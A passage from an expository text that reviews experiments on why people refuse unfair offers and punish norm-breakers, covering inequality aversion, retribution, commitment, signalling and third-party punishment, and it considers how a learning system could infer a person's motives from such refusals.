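Experimenters have separated the desire for equality from the desire for retribution by testing refusals that leave the gap between players unchanged. In a study by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that Fehr and Schmidt describe in their survey, 56 per cent of responders rejected an 8/2 split under the usual rules. In another version, 19 per cent rejected the same split even though rejection took 2 from each player, leaving 6/0, so the proposer stayed ahead by 6. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of the usual refusals (19 out of 56) fit a pure taste for punishment.

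That estimate may be too low. Each unit of the fee imposes four units of fine under the usual rules but only one in the second version, so some of those who stopped refusing may have wanted retribution but found it too expensive.

A brain-imaging study by de Quervain and colleagues, also in the survey, offers some evidence that punishing is satisfying in itself. Investors whose partners had abused their trust could assign punishment points. In one condition, the points took money from the partner at no cost to the investor, and in another they changed nobody's money. The dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when the points took money from the partner. Among investors who punished as much as they could when it was free, those with more activity in this region spent more on punishment when it cost them money. This suggests they expected satisfaction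 from punishing and paid for it. The study doesn't show whether they enjoyed the cheat's loss or the smaller gap between their earnings, since taking money from a cheat who is ahead produces both.

Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested more directly whether people punish free riders to reduce inequality. They measured the inequality aversion of 320 people with a separate set of choices about dividing money, then had them play one round of the public goods game in groups of four. In some groups, a tax redistributed earnings before players could pay to punish each other. If people punish for this reason, those who dislike inequality most should punish more, and redistribution should reduce punishment. Neither effect was statistically significant.

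However, in an exploratory analysis, richer players received more punishment in groups with very unequal starting amounts, and this pattern disappeared after redistribution. Inequality may therefore influence punishment mainly when it is large. The experiment suggests that the wish for equality is not the main reason people punish free riders, but its null result can't rule out a modest role.

Spite is harder to isolate. Fehr and Schmidt report that in an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, 23 per cent of participants reduced the other player's payoff when that player was better off. Fehr and Schmidt call this spiteful, but a large α would produce the same behaviour. Clear evidence of spite requires a target who has done nothing wrong and is not ahead.

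Fehr and Schmidt's original formula excludes people who enjoy being ahead, whose β would be below zero. They believe that such people exist but have almost no effect on the results of the games they study. A learning system can't safely exclude them, whether or not it should act on spiteful wishes. If it did, it would mistake a spiteful refusal for envy and wrongly predict that the person would be content once the other side had lost its lead.

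### Learning a preference from someone else

People can learn these preferences from others. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) had 200 participants respond to ultimatum offers ranging from 10 to 90 cents of a dollar. The participants then made decisions on behalf of another responder, the "Teacher", and learned after each one whether the Teacher would have preferred to accept or reject. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only offers that gave the Teacher the smaller share. For the other half, the Teacher also rejected offers that gave the Teacher the larger share. Finally, all participants decided for themselves again.

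In both groups, participants now rejected low offers more often, by roughly 12 to 18 percentage points. Only those whose Teacher also turned down generous offers became more likely to do so themselves, by roughly 9 points for offers of 70 cents and 12 points for offers of 90. Rejections of equal splits didn't rise in either group, so participants had not simply become more likely to refuse any offer.

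A second experiment tested whether participants had learned a general attitude or only the correct response to each offer. The Teacher gave no feedback on the most unequal splits. Participants still became more likely to reject offers of 10 cents when deciding for themselves. Among those whose Teacher disliked being ahead, rejections of 90 cents rose by only about 6 points, just short of statistical significance. These participants had clearly learned to reject 90 cents on the Teacher's behalf, so they seem to have inferred the Teacher's attitude without fully adopting it.

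In both experiments, a model that estimated the Teacher's α and β from the feedback best matched participants' choices for the Teacher, outperforming models that learned a separate response to each offer. Participants apparently inferred a goal instead of copying individual refusals, which is close to reward learning.

It is less clear what the participants themselves adopted. Refusing 90 cents so that a stranger loses 10 fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula only if 0.9 − 0.8β is negative, which requires a β above 1.125, beyond the limit Fehr and Schmidt consider plausible. Participants may instead have adopted a rule that one should refuse unequal splits, or guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. The experiments used one anonymous Teacher, and they measured the change straight after the lessons, so they don't show how long it lasts.

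A terminal preference can still change. Someone who recently learned to dislike unequal splits may now refuse them for that reason alone. An assistant that estimated its owner's α from last year's sales should therefore give recent refusals more weight and be less certain the older its evidence is. It should also be careful when pooling evidence from several people. If five neighbours began refusing low offers after watching a sixth do so, the six refusals are not independent evidence of how much people in the street dislike unfair prices.

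## Refusal as a threat or a commitment

A responder with no dislike of inequality and no wish for retribution may still turn down 2 dollars out of 10 to get better offers later. Refusing works only if proposers believe the responder would refuse again.

### Why a selfish threat fails in a single game

A responder can announce that they will refuse less than half, and game theorists use backward induction to check whether the proposer should believe it. They work out what the last player will do in each situation, and then what the earlier player should do in anticipation. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, apply this to a game in which two players split 4 euros in whole euros. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive offer and is indifferent about an offer of 0, so the proposer offers 0 or 1, depending on whether they expect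 the responder to accept 0.

Threatening to refuse 1 euro doesn't help a selfish responder, who will accept once the offer is made because refusing can no longer change it. A threat is credible only if the person would want to carry it out when the time comes. If the proposer knew that the responder would refuse 1 euro, the best offer would be 2. Responders who can't bring themselves to accept 1 euro therefore earn more than those who can, provided the proposer knows which kind they are facing.

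### When refusing pays

Like a fine, a selfish responder's refusal can pay for itself over later meetings, even when nobody knows how many there will be. Suppose the same two people split 10 dollars again and again, and after each round there is a probability of 0.8 that they play another. The expected number of later rounds is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

The proposer offers 2 dollars, so refusing costs the responder 2 dollars now. With probability q, the refusal raises every later offer from 2 to 4 dollars. Otherwise it changes nothing. Over four later rounds, the expected gain is 4 × 2 × q = 8q dollars, so refusing pays when q is at least 0.25. The threshold depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last. If the probability of another round after each one is 0.9, the two can expect nine more rounds, and a q of about 0.11 is enough. If it is 0.5, they can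 expect only one more, and the responder only breaks even if the refusal is certain to work.

A purely selfish person can therefore behave like someone with a strong taste for fairness. For example, suppose a responder expects nine more rounds and thinks that refusing 4 dollars has an even chance of raising later offers from 4 to 5 dollars. Refusing costs the responder 4 dollars now but gains 4.50 on average later. A learning system that scored only the current round would need an envy weight α above 2 to explain the refusal, although the true α is zero.

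The argument is weaker when both players know which round is the last. If both are selfish and know this about each other, the responder will accept anything in round ten. A refusal in round nine then can't affect the final offer, so the responder accepts in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails if the proposer suspects that the responder might really hate low offers. Offering 2 dollars earns the proposer 8 if the responder accepts, while offering 4 earns a safe 6. A proposer who thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the lower offer will be refused does better by offering 4. A selfish responder can then profit by refusing early and passing for someone who hates low offers. As Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, faking this is worthwhile only if some people really do hate them.

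People do use refusals to influence later offers. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher had responders play ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each against a new proposer. In one condition, proposers could see what the responder had refused before. The average minimum that responders would accept was about 3 units without this information and rose immediately to more than 4 when proposers had it. Of 94 responders, 82 per cent raised their minimum, and the rest kept it roughly constant. Reputation explains the rise, but not why responders demanded about 3 units when they could not build a reputation.

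In another of their experiments, proposers whose offer had just been refused raised their next offer by 7 per cent of the sum, even though it went to someone else. If the person who refused received an increase of that size in each of four more rounds of 10 dollars, they would gain 2.80 dollars, slightly more than the 2 dollars they gave up. The same arithmetic applies to people who know that a learning system will adjust to their refusals.

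### Anger as a commitment

In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions solve the problem of credibility. Insulted people get angry and want to refuse, without working out whether refusing will pay. A proposer who expects this anger has a reason to offer more, even in a game played only once. Akdeniz and van Veelen, who build on Frank, call this behaviour "rationally irrational". Refusing loses money, but being someone who refuses can earn more than the refusals lose.

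For this to work, proposers need some sign of the anger before they make their offer. *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, a paper on facial expressions in the ultimatum game, describes earlier research in which negotiators conceded more when the other side was angry about the offer, because they took the anger as a sign of that side's limits. They did not concede more when the other side was angry at them personally.

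Stating a threat can also help. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which then grew to 100. The other player proposed how to split the 100, and the investor could refuse. Threatening to refuse low offers got investors better ones. The threats would have had no effect if all the players had been selfish and had known this about each other.

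It is less clear how far the anger has to override a person's other motives. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* describes a version in which emotion overrides self-interest and possibly the person's own wish for fair outcomes. Akdeniz and van Veelen's account requires only that a responder prefer walking away to accepting a bad offer. If anger makes refusing worth 3 dollars to a responder, their threat to refuse is credible against an offer of 2 dollars but not 4, and a proposer who knows this will offer slightly more than 3. This milder version fits the evidence that people refuse and punish less as the cost rises. The first version better fits the refusals that Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues observed in the impunity game, where refusing costs the proposer nothing.

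### Why a disposition evolved and what the person wants

Frank's theory is about a disposition's function, meaning the advantage that allowed it to spread, rather than the motive, which is what the person wants when they act. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, call the function "deep logic" and the motive "surface logic", and illustrate the difference with food. A liking for calorie-dense food helped people survive when calories were scarce. Someone who takes a second slice of cake today wants the cake, and would still enjoy it if told that food is plentiful.

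Anger at low offers may have spread because it won people better treatment, even if the angry responder wants only to keep the proposer from getting away with it. That would be a terminal preference with a strategic origin. A refusal is a strategic threat only if the person refuses in order to gain something.

The same change can happen within a lifetime. A market trader might start by refusing low prices to make dealers offer more, and after thirty years find such prices offensive in themselves. When she retires and sells her remaining stock to strangers, she still refuses low offers. An assistant that knew her history and classed her refusals as bargaining tactics would sell her goods at prices she hates. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake and treat a bargaining tactic as a value, since evidence that people in general evolved a taste for fairness doesn't show that a particular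 dealer isn't refusing in order to get a better price.

### Models of how refusing could spread

It is not obvious how a disposition to refuse could spread if refusing costs money. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) studied this in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* by simulating a population of 100 players. Each player had a usual offer and a minimum they would accept. Players who earned more left more offspring, who inherited both numbers with small random changes. The offspring can also represent people who imitate successful players.

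When players knew nothing about each other's past, offers and the minimums players would accept both fell close to zero. Nowak and colleagues then let a fraction of the players learn of each accepted offer. A proposer offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. As this fraction rose, offers and minimums both climbed towards half the sum, although no two players had to meet twice.

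A simpler version with only two possible offers, 4 and 2 out of 10, shows why. Suppose that most proposers normally offer 4, but one time in ten such a proposer finds out that the responder would take 2 and offers only that. Responders who accept anything then average 3.80 from these proposers, while those who insist on 4 always get 4. Insisting therefore gains 0.20 per meeting with these proposers, but it loses 2 per meeting with a stingy proposer, who never offers more than 2. Insisting earns more overall as long as fewer than one proposer in eleven is stingy. A population that starts out stingy can therefore stay that way, but Nowak and colleagues show that random fluctuations favour the fair outcome in the long run.

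Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt this model with fewer restrictions. Proposers learn the responder's minimum with a fixed probability, and their reactions to it also evolve. Minimums again rise as proposers become better informed, even if the information is unreliable or incomplete. When proposers always know the minimum, responders end up demanding nearly everything, an outcome Nowak and colleagues had excluded by assumption. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that real responders demand less because proposers can commit themselves too, and the rules of the game make commitment easier for proposers.

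Some earlier models account for refusals without assuming that refusing brings any benefit. In the model by Gale and colleagues, responders make mistakes that cost them little, and these mistakes persist and make proposers cautious. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, modelled evolution with random mutations. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that in both models a mutant's strategy can come from anywhere in the range, so the average mutant demands about half the sum. This alone raises the average offer and the average minimum that responders accept. When they let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, both fell considerably.

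They also compared the predictions with data. If refusing never brings a benefit, a minimum of zero should be the most common, and higher minimums should be increasingly rare. But in data they pooled from eight studies, fewer people had a minimum below 25 per cent of the sum than between 25 and 50 per cent, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. This doesn't establish that commitment is the reason, because a group norm could also make refusals beneficial. Under commitment, though, the gain goes to the person known to refuse rather than to whoever meets the proposer next.

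The commitment models work only if proposers can tell who is committed, and people who only pretend to be committed would do better still. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect an endless contest between proposers, the truly committed and the fakers. They cite an experiment in which people who saw only photographs guessed better than chance who had refused an unfair offer. A reputation for refusing can also hurt responders, because proposers who can choose their partners prefer responders who refuse less.

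In all these models a player's minimum is just a number. It could stand for anger, a dislike of inequality or a trained habit, so the simulations can explain why refusing is advantageous without showing what people who refuse want.

### Are one-shot refusals misfiring habits?

Many evolutionary researchers think people refuse anonymous one-off offers because they are applying habits from a world where people usually met again. Zaatari and Trivers, who ran the ultimatum game with 153 young Jamaicans, argue that the sense of injustice evolved for repeated dealings, and that it would be surprising if it had evolved for anonymous encounters that rarely happen. Only 15 participants refused, so their data provide little evidence about refusals. Burnham, in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, likewise considers the costly punishment of strangers maladaptive and attributes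 it to selection among individuals, not groups.

Krasnow and Delton add that people can rarely be sure they won't meet someone again, and that wrongly assuming they won't can do more harm than wrongly assuming they will. Suppose a refusal costs 2 dollars and would bring in 10 over a lasting relationship. Refusing then makes money on average if the chance of such a relationship is above 20 per cent, so even someone who is 75 per cent sure of never meeting the proposer again should refuse. In simulations by Krasnow, Delton and their colleagues, agents facing this kind of uncertainty evolved to cooperate even with partners they would never see again. Those simulations were about generosity, so applying them to the refusal of a stranger's offer is an analogy.

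Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reply that participants understand when a game is played only once. After a series of one-shot public goods games, they asked 120 people whether they had believed they would remain anonymous and meet new partners each time, and 96 per cent said yes. The questions first reminded participants of the instructions, which may have encouraged agreement. The jump in minimums when reputation became possible is better evidence, because people's behaviour shows that they notice the difference.

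Fehr and Henrich also argue that anger is sensitive to circumstances. In one experiment, responders who faced the proposer alone refused an offer of 20 per cent with a probability of 0.8. The probability fell to 0.15 when five responders competed and the proposer could profit if any one of them accepted. Competing responders who believed that all their rivals would refuse were as willing to refuse as those who faced the proposer alone. A fixed habit of rejecting low offers would not produce this pattern. Fehr and Henrich add that other primates also live in small groups and deal with each other repeatedly, but show nothing close to this behaviour.

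Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, still describes the field as divided into two camps. The reply works well if "misfiring" means that responders wrongly believe they will meet the proposer again, since the evidence is strongly against this for most participants. It works much less well if "misfiring" means that responders know they won't but feel an anger that evolved for repeated encounters, because then it doesn't matter whether they understand the game. Krasnow and Delton compare this with attraction, which doesn't disappear when a man knows that a woman is using contraception.

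A learning system should distinguish mistaken refusals from those that express a terminal preference. A responder who refuses because they falsely believe they will meet the other party again is making a mistake that information can correct, and the system shouldn't repeat it in a deal that really is one-off. A responder who knows the deal is one-off and still wants to refuse has a terminal preference, even if the anger behind the refusal evolved for bargaining.

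## Punishment as enforcement of a norm and as a message

A responder who refuses a low offer has a grievance and may hope for better offers, so norm enforcement is easier to detect when the punisher has nothing to gain from the target or has lost nothing. Experimenters have designed games with each feature.

### Fining strangers

In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published a public goods experiment in which 240 students played in groups of four that changed every round, so that no two students met more than once. In half of the rounds, students could pay one unit to fine another group member three units. A free rider who learned to contribute more would do so in someone else's group, so the punisher could never earn back the cost of the fine. *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (Elster 2005) discusses this design, which excludes reputation as a motive.

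Even so, about 84 per cent of the students paid to fine someone at least once. In roughly three quarters of cases, someone who had contributed more than average fined someone who had contributed less than average. Players started by contributing a little over half of what they had when fines were not allowed, and close to 60 per cent when they were. The gap then widened, and by the last round without fines, well over half of the players gave nothing.

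The fines benefited whoever met the free rider next, as a norm enforcer would want, but the punishers may not have cared about that. Each free rider had cost them money and ended up richer than they did, so retribution or envy could have produced the same fines. Participants also said they would be angry if they met a free rider, but people can be angry about a broken rule, a personal loss or someone else getting ahead unfairly.

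### Punishment by people who lost nothing

Two years later, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, tested whether people punish when they have lost nothing themselves. A dictator had 100 points and could give up to 50 to a recipient who had none. An onlooker with 50 points could then pay to fine the dictator 3 points for each point spent. At every transfer below 50, roughly 60 per cent of the 22 onlookers paid something. When the dictator gave nothing, onlookers spent 14 points on average, which cost the dictator 42. That left the dictator with 58 points, compared with 50 for one who split equally, so giving nothing was still more profitable when there was only one onlooker.

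Envy could still explain these fines. Any dictator who gave away less than half had more than the onlooker's 50 points, so an onlooker with a high envy weight α would pay to reduce that lead. In a second game that tested this, two players each had 10 points and could keep them or pass them to the other player, and the experimenter tripled any points passed. When one player passed the points and the other kept theirs, 11 of 24 onlookers fined the one who kept them. When both players kept their points, 5 of the 24 still paid to fine them, which envy cannot explain because the onlooker had 40 points and each player had only 25.

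The fall from 11 to five also suggests that the rule is conditional cooperation, as the review *Social Norms Human Cooperation* (2004) describes it. Under this rule, people should cooperate if others do, and someone else's refusal to cooperate is a legitimate excuse. Envy may also explain part of the fall, because the lone defector was far ahead of the onlooker, while the mutual defectors were behind the onlooker.

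Fehr and Fischbacher also compared victims with outsiders. In one condition the recipient of a dictator's transfer could fine that dictator, and in another the recipient could fine only a dictator from a different group. For each 10 points that a dictator's transfer fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and outsiders about 2.1. If victims care about the rule as much as outsiders do, the rule explains a little under half of what victims spend, and having suffered the loss explains the rest. This division is rough because victims also fell further behind the dictator than outsiders did. Envy explains the outsiders' punishment poorly, since outsiders whose own dictator had been generous were less far behind the dictator they could fine but did not punish detectably less.

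The punishers did not always follow the rule they enforced. In a version of the second game with punishment across groups, 6 of the 15 players who had kept their own points paid to fine a stranger who had kept points while the stranger's partner cooperated. A learning system that observes someone penalising an act shouldn't assume that this person never does it.

### Strong reciprocity and its critics

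Fehr and Henrich interpret such results as evidence of what they call strong reciprocity, a disposition to repay gifts and to punish people who break norms of cooperation and fairness, even in anonymous, one-time encounters with strangers. The thesis treats both tendencies as part of a single commitment to fair dealing, which suggests that people who refuse unfair offers will also tend to be fair when they have the power to be unfair.

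Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested that prediction in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012). Their participants also played dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Participants who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to behave generously or return money in these games. The researchers suggested that many people reject unfair offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

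In a published reply, Boris Egloff and colleagues reported almost the same result from a large German survey, even though the survey relied on people's descriptions of themselves and so had different weaknesses from the games. The correlation between people's willingness to return favours and their willingness to avenge wrongs was 0.002. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that altruism outside the laboratory didn't predict refusal either. People who had shown extraordinary altruism, such as by donating a kidney to a stranger, rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group.

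A correlation can be zero because two groups with opposite tendencies cancel each other out. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found two such groups among 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs. Participants played the ultimatum game, a third-party punishment game and seven games that measured how well they treated others when they had nothing to gain. The scores below combine those seven games, with zero as the average and one unit equal to one standard deviation.

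| | Paid to punish as an onlooker | Did not pay as an onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at least one unfair offer | 144 people, score 0.35 | 119 people, score −0.33 |
| Rejected no unfair offer | 61 people, score 0.53 | 129 people, score −0.29 |

People who punished unfairness on someone else's behalf tended to treat others well themselves. Refusing on one's own behalf showed no such link. Among people who never punished as onlookers, those who rejected unfair offers were about as selfish as those who accepted everything. An assistant that has only seen its owner refuse low prices therefore has little reason to conclude that the owner would object to underpaying someone else. It would learn more from seeing the owner stop doing business with a dealer who had cheated a neighbour.

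Yamagishi and colleagues call the 119 people spiteful punishers. The data don't fully justify that label, because spite needs no provocation and these people were responding to an unfair offer. A high envy weight, retribution or a wish not to look weak could also explain their behavior. The 119 also had a slightly larger left caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, than the 144 who punished in both games. The researchers infer that the pleasure of punishing comes from making the target suffer. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and the size of a brain region is weak evidence of what someone enjoys.

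### Fines against cooperators

If fines enforce cooperation, they should fall on people who contribute little. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities and found that who gets fined varies by city. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, players rarely fined anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had. In others, including Athens and Muscat, players often did. This "antisocial punishment," as Herrmann and colleagues called it, was more common where surveys showed weak norms against cheating the public and where the rule of law was weak. Contributions in those places stayed low.

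Some of these fines were probably revenge. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and players who had been fined in one round tended to punish high contributors in the next, perhaps because they guessed that the cooperators had fined them. Other players may have seen large contributions as showing off, or as pressure to match them, in which case their fines enforced a different norm. A learning system that treats every fine as evidence of a breach of cooperation will wrongly infer that these targets failed to cooperate. To avoid this error, it needs data on how much the target contributed compared with the punisher and on what had happened earlier.

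Punishment by onlookers also varies between populations. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2006) found that people in all 15 populations studied were willing to pay for some punishment as behaviour became more unequal, but the amount differed greatly. Populations that punished more were also more altruistic. This is compatible with the zero correlation in Yamagishi's first study, because a group can have strong norms of both sharing and punishing even if the members who punish are no more generous than their neighbours.

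Fairness can also exist with little punishment. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich compared Fijian villagers on Yasawa Island with American students. The villagers were much less willing to punish in both the ultimatum and third-party games, and most accepted offers of zero. They may think that refusing is the wrong way to object, or that dealing with a selfish neighbour is someone else's job, but a system that judged values from refusals alone would conclude that they do not object to getting nothing.

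### Punishing to look trustworthy

Onlookers may also punish to impress others. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) proposed that third-party punishment works as a costly signal of trustworthiness. In their experiments, some participants could pay to punish a selfish stranger before another player, the sender, decided how much money to entrust to them in a trust game. Senders entrusted more to people who had punished, and those people returned more. When participants could also help the stranger's victim, senders relied on whether they had helped and gave less weight to whether they had punished.

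Such a punisher need not care about the victim or the rule. If paying 10p to punish persuades the next player to entrust money that earns the punisher an extra 15p, the punisher makes a 5p profit. This punishment is strategic by the definitions used here, even though its audience is a bystander and not the target.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, turned this idea into a formula:

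value of punishing = direct value + w × P(audience forms the desired impression)

The direct value covers the cost to the punisher, the harm to the target and any benefit to society. The weight w measures how much the punisher cares about the audience, and P is the probability that the act creates the right impression. The audience infers from the act what sort of person would choose it.

The formula implies that people who care enough about their audience might punish more as the fee rises. A higher fee lowers the direct value, but it can raise P, because paying a large fee is better evidence of unselfishness than paying a small one. Demand for punishment fell as the fee rose in earlier experiments, but this doesn't refute the prediction, since participants there were anonymous. Radkani and colleagues found no experiment that had varied only the fee, so the prediction has not yet been tested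 that way.

Experiments did support related predictions. In one by Batistoni and colleagues, participants had 50 cents and could spend up to 45 on punishing an unfair dictator. They punished more often, and spent more, when a person who would soon decide whether to trust them was watching. Jordan and Rand found that observed participants punished less if they had already had an opportunity to help. Rai found that offering people a small payment made them less willing to punish, perhaps because it made punishing look greedy, but that very large payments restored their willingness.

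Signalling doesn't entirely replace the norm explanation, because the signal depends on a norm that observers already share. Punishing makes someone look trustworthy only if observers think decent people object to the act. These experiments also don't explain why people punish anonymously, unless those people imagine an audience or follow a habit learned where reputations matter. Comparing open with hidden punishment is the natural way to separate these explanations.

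### A penalty as a message to the target

Someone who enforces a rule wants the target to learn what the rule is. Most fines both hurt and inform, but a harmless penalty only informs. If you fine a colleague one penny for interrupting people, the fine is too small to outweigh what they gain by interrupting, but they will understand that you want them to stop. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, tested how people think about such penalties in four experiments. Participants expected harmless penalties with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. They also looked for the message behind a penalty, and expected targets to learn more when that message was easy to infer.

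This preference is hard to reconcile with retribution, because a penalty that takes nothing wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer to lose. It doesn't rule out a strategic motive, since a penny fine may also be a cheap way to get better treatment for oneself. The first and last experiments measured what people expect to happen, but real targets may ignore a penalty that costs them nothing.

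*Undoing harm* compares penalties meant to reverse a harmful act, such as making a vandal repaint a fence, with penalties meant to hurt the person who did it, such as taking away the vandal's phone. Participants thought that someone who received the first kind was more likely to change for the better. When the recipient misunderstood which kind they had received, participants' predictions depended on what the recipient believed rather than on the punisher's intention or the actual penalty. So if a punisher's aim is to teach, the record of a penalty should include how the target probably understood it. How the target interprets a penalty is also a question for learning machines, which may process it only as a score.

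### Inferring the rule and the motive together

Observers of a penalty have to work out two things at once: how wrong the act was, and why this person punished it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a model of how they do it. The model starts with an observer's idea of how an authority chooses among possible penalties:

value of a penalty = a × effect on the authority + b × effect on the target + c × proportionality

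The weight a represents the authority's selfishness. The weight b is positive if the authority wants to protect the target, negative if it wants to hurt the target, and near zero if it is impartial. The weight c is how much the authority cares about justice. Proportionality is highest when the harm done by the penalty matches the wrongness of the act, and falls when the penalty is too lenient or too harsh. The authority then chooses using the noisy-rational rule.

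The observer knows the penalty but not the three weights or the wrongness of the act. Bayes' rule updates beliefs about all four together. A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an act is either harmless (wrongness 0) or serious (wrongness 2), and the authority can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly (harm of 0, 1 or 2). A just authority loses 2 units of value for each step by which the penalty misses the wrongness. A hostile authority gains 1 unit for each step of harm and ignores wrongness. With consistency set to 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

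| | Nothing | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just authority, serious act | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| Just authority, harmless act | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Hostile authority, either act | 9% | 24% | 67% |

Anna and Ben correctly apply the same rule to the same harsh penalty, but they start with different beliefs. Anna starts out 90 per cent sure that the authority is just and 50 per cent sure that the act is serious. After the penalty, she is 91 per cent sure that the act is serious, and her confidence that the authority is just falls only to 86 per cent. Ben starts out 90 per cent sure that the act is harmless and 50 per cent sure that the authority is just. After the penalty, he is 87 per cent sure that the authority is hostile, and his belief that the act is serious rises only from 10 to 20 per cent.

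A learning system can interpret its owner's angry review of a restaurant in two ways. If it assumes that its owner is fair, it will treat the review as evidence that the restaurant did something wrong. If it is confident that the restaurant did nothing wrong, it will conclude that its owner holds a grudge. The system can't determine from the review alone which starting assumption was right.

### How people's inferences compare with the model

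Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 1,254 people in total. They invented societies with unfamiliar acts and penalties to prevent participants from relying on existing opinions. In one story, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's concern for justice, bias and selfishness on seven-point scales, once before they knew the authority's choice and again for each of the three possible choices.

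The first experiment (358 people) varied what participants knew about the act or the authority. When they knew that the authority cared about justice but knew nothing about the act, they rated a punished act about 1.3 points more wrong than an unpunished one. The difference was about half as large when the story said that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. When participants believed that the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing, but when they believed that the act was harmless, they rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points less concerned.

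Failing to punish can be as revealing as punishing. In an earlier, smaller study, *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), participants' opinions of an authority changed most when it left a very harmful act unpunished. Mild or harsh punishment of such an act changed their opinions only a little, because they already expected authorities to be fairly just.

The second of the three later experiments (535 people) varied the relationship between the authority and the target. Participants learned more about whether an act was wrong when the authority punished an ally or spared a competitor, because bias would have favored the opposite decision. The same penalty is therefore better evidence of a rule when the authority imposes it on an ally rather than a rival.

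The third experiment (361 people) varied whether punishing was costly or beneficial to the authority. Authorities who acted against their own interest seemed less selfish and more concerned with justice. The cost didn't affect how wrong the act seemed, but this was a weak test because participants had already been told whether the act was wrong. The results are therefore clearer about what people infer from a costly penalty about the punisher than about the rule.

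The model predicted how beliefs would change in the second and third experiments, with its settings fixed using only the first. Its predictions correlated with people's average changes at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.90 for bias, 0.77 for justice and 0.65 for selfishness. Simpler models that linked each judgement directly to the severity of the penalty did worse on all four. The model missed some patterns, such as participants' belief that disproportionate authorities were more selfish in general. The experiments concern observers' beliefs about fictional authorities, so they don't show that observers are right about why real people punish.

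### When more punishment doesn't settle a disagreement

In a further experiment, Radkani and colleagues tested whether people who see the same penalties often enough end up agreeing. Participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days.

In one comparison, 57 people started out believing that daxing was wrong, and 52 didn't know whether it was wrong but believed that the authority was just. After four penalties, the two groups' average ratings of wrongness differed by only 0.05 points, and both groups thought that the authority was just. The second comparison was between the same 57 people and 56 others who started out believing that daxing was harmless. Neither group knew anything about the authority at first. After the four penalties, their average ratings still differed by 2.0 points on wrongness, and had also come to differ by 1.7 points on how much the authority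 cared about justice.

Real observers differ in these ways. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about deference to authority rated the authority as more just and the act as more wrong before they knew whether the authority would punish it. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises punishers to make a penalty look proportionate and motivated by concern for the person's future, but says this may not be enough when observers strongly believe the opposite.

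A punisher who anticipates all this may adjust the penalty to suit the audience. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* distinguishes authorities who want to change people's moral beliefs from authorities who want people to think well of them, and simulates how each would punish in front of a divided public. The two aims can conflict. A manager who thinks an act is serious, but whose staff mostly think it is harmless, might choose a mild penalty to avoid looking like a bully. Anyone who judged the manager's disapproval by that penalty would underestimate how serious the manager thinks the act is.

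## Comparisons that separate the motives

An experimenter can investigate why someone refuses or punishes by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the person still does it. A responder who stops refusing once a refusal no longer costs the proposer money probably wanted that loss, or something that follows from it. Researchers have changed who loses by a refusal, who learns of a punishment, who made the unfair choice, what other ways people have to object, and how long they have to wait.

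Most of these experiments match strangers for a single game, or change partners so often that nobody can build a reputation. A purely strategic person gains nothing by refusing in any version. The comparisons are therefore better at separating terminal preferences from norm enforcement than at measuring how often people make threats when they expect to meet again.

### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

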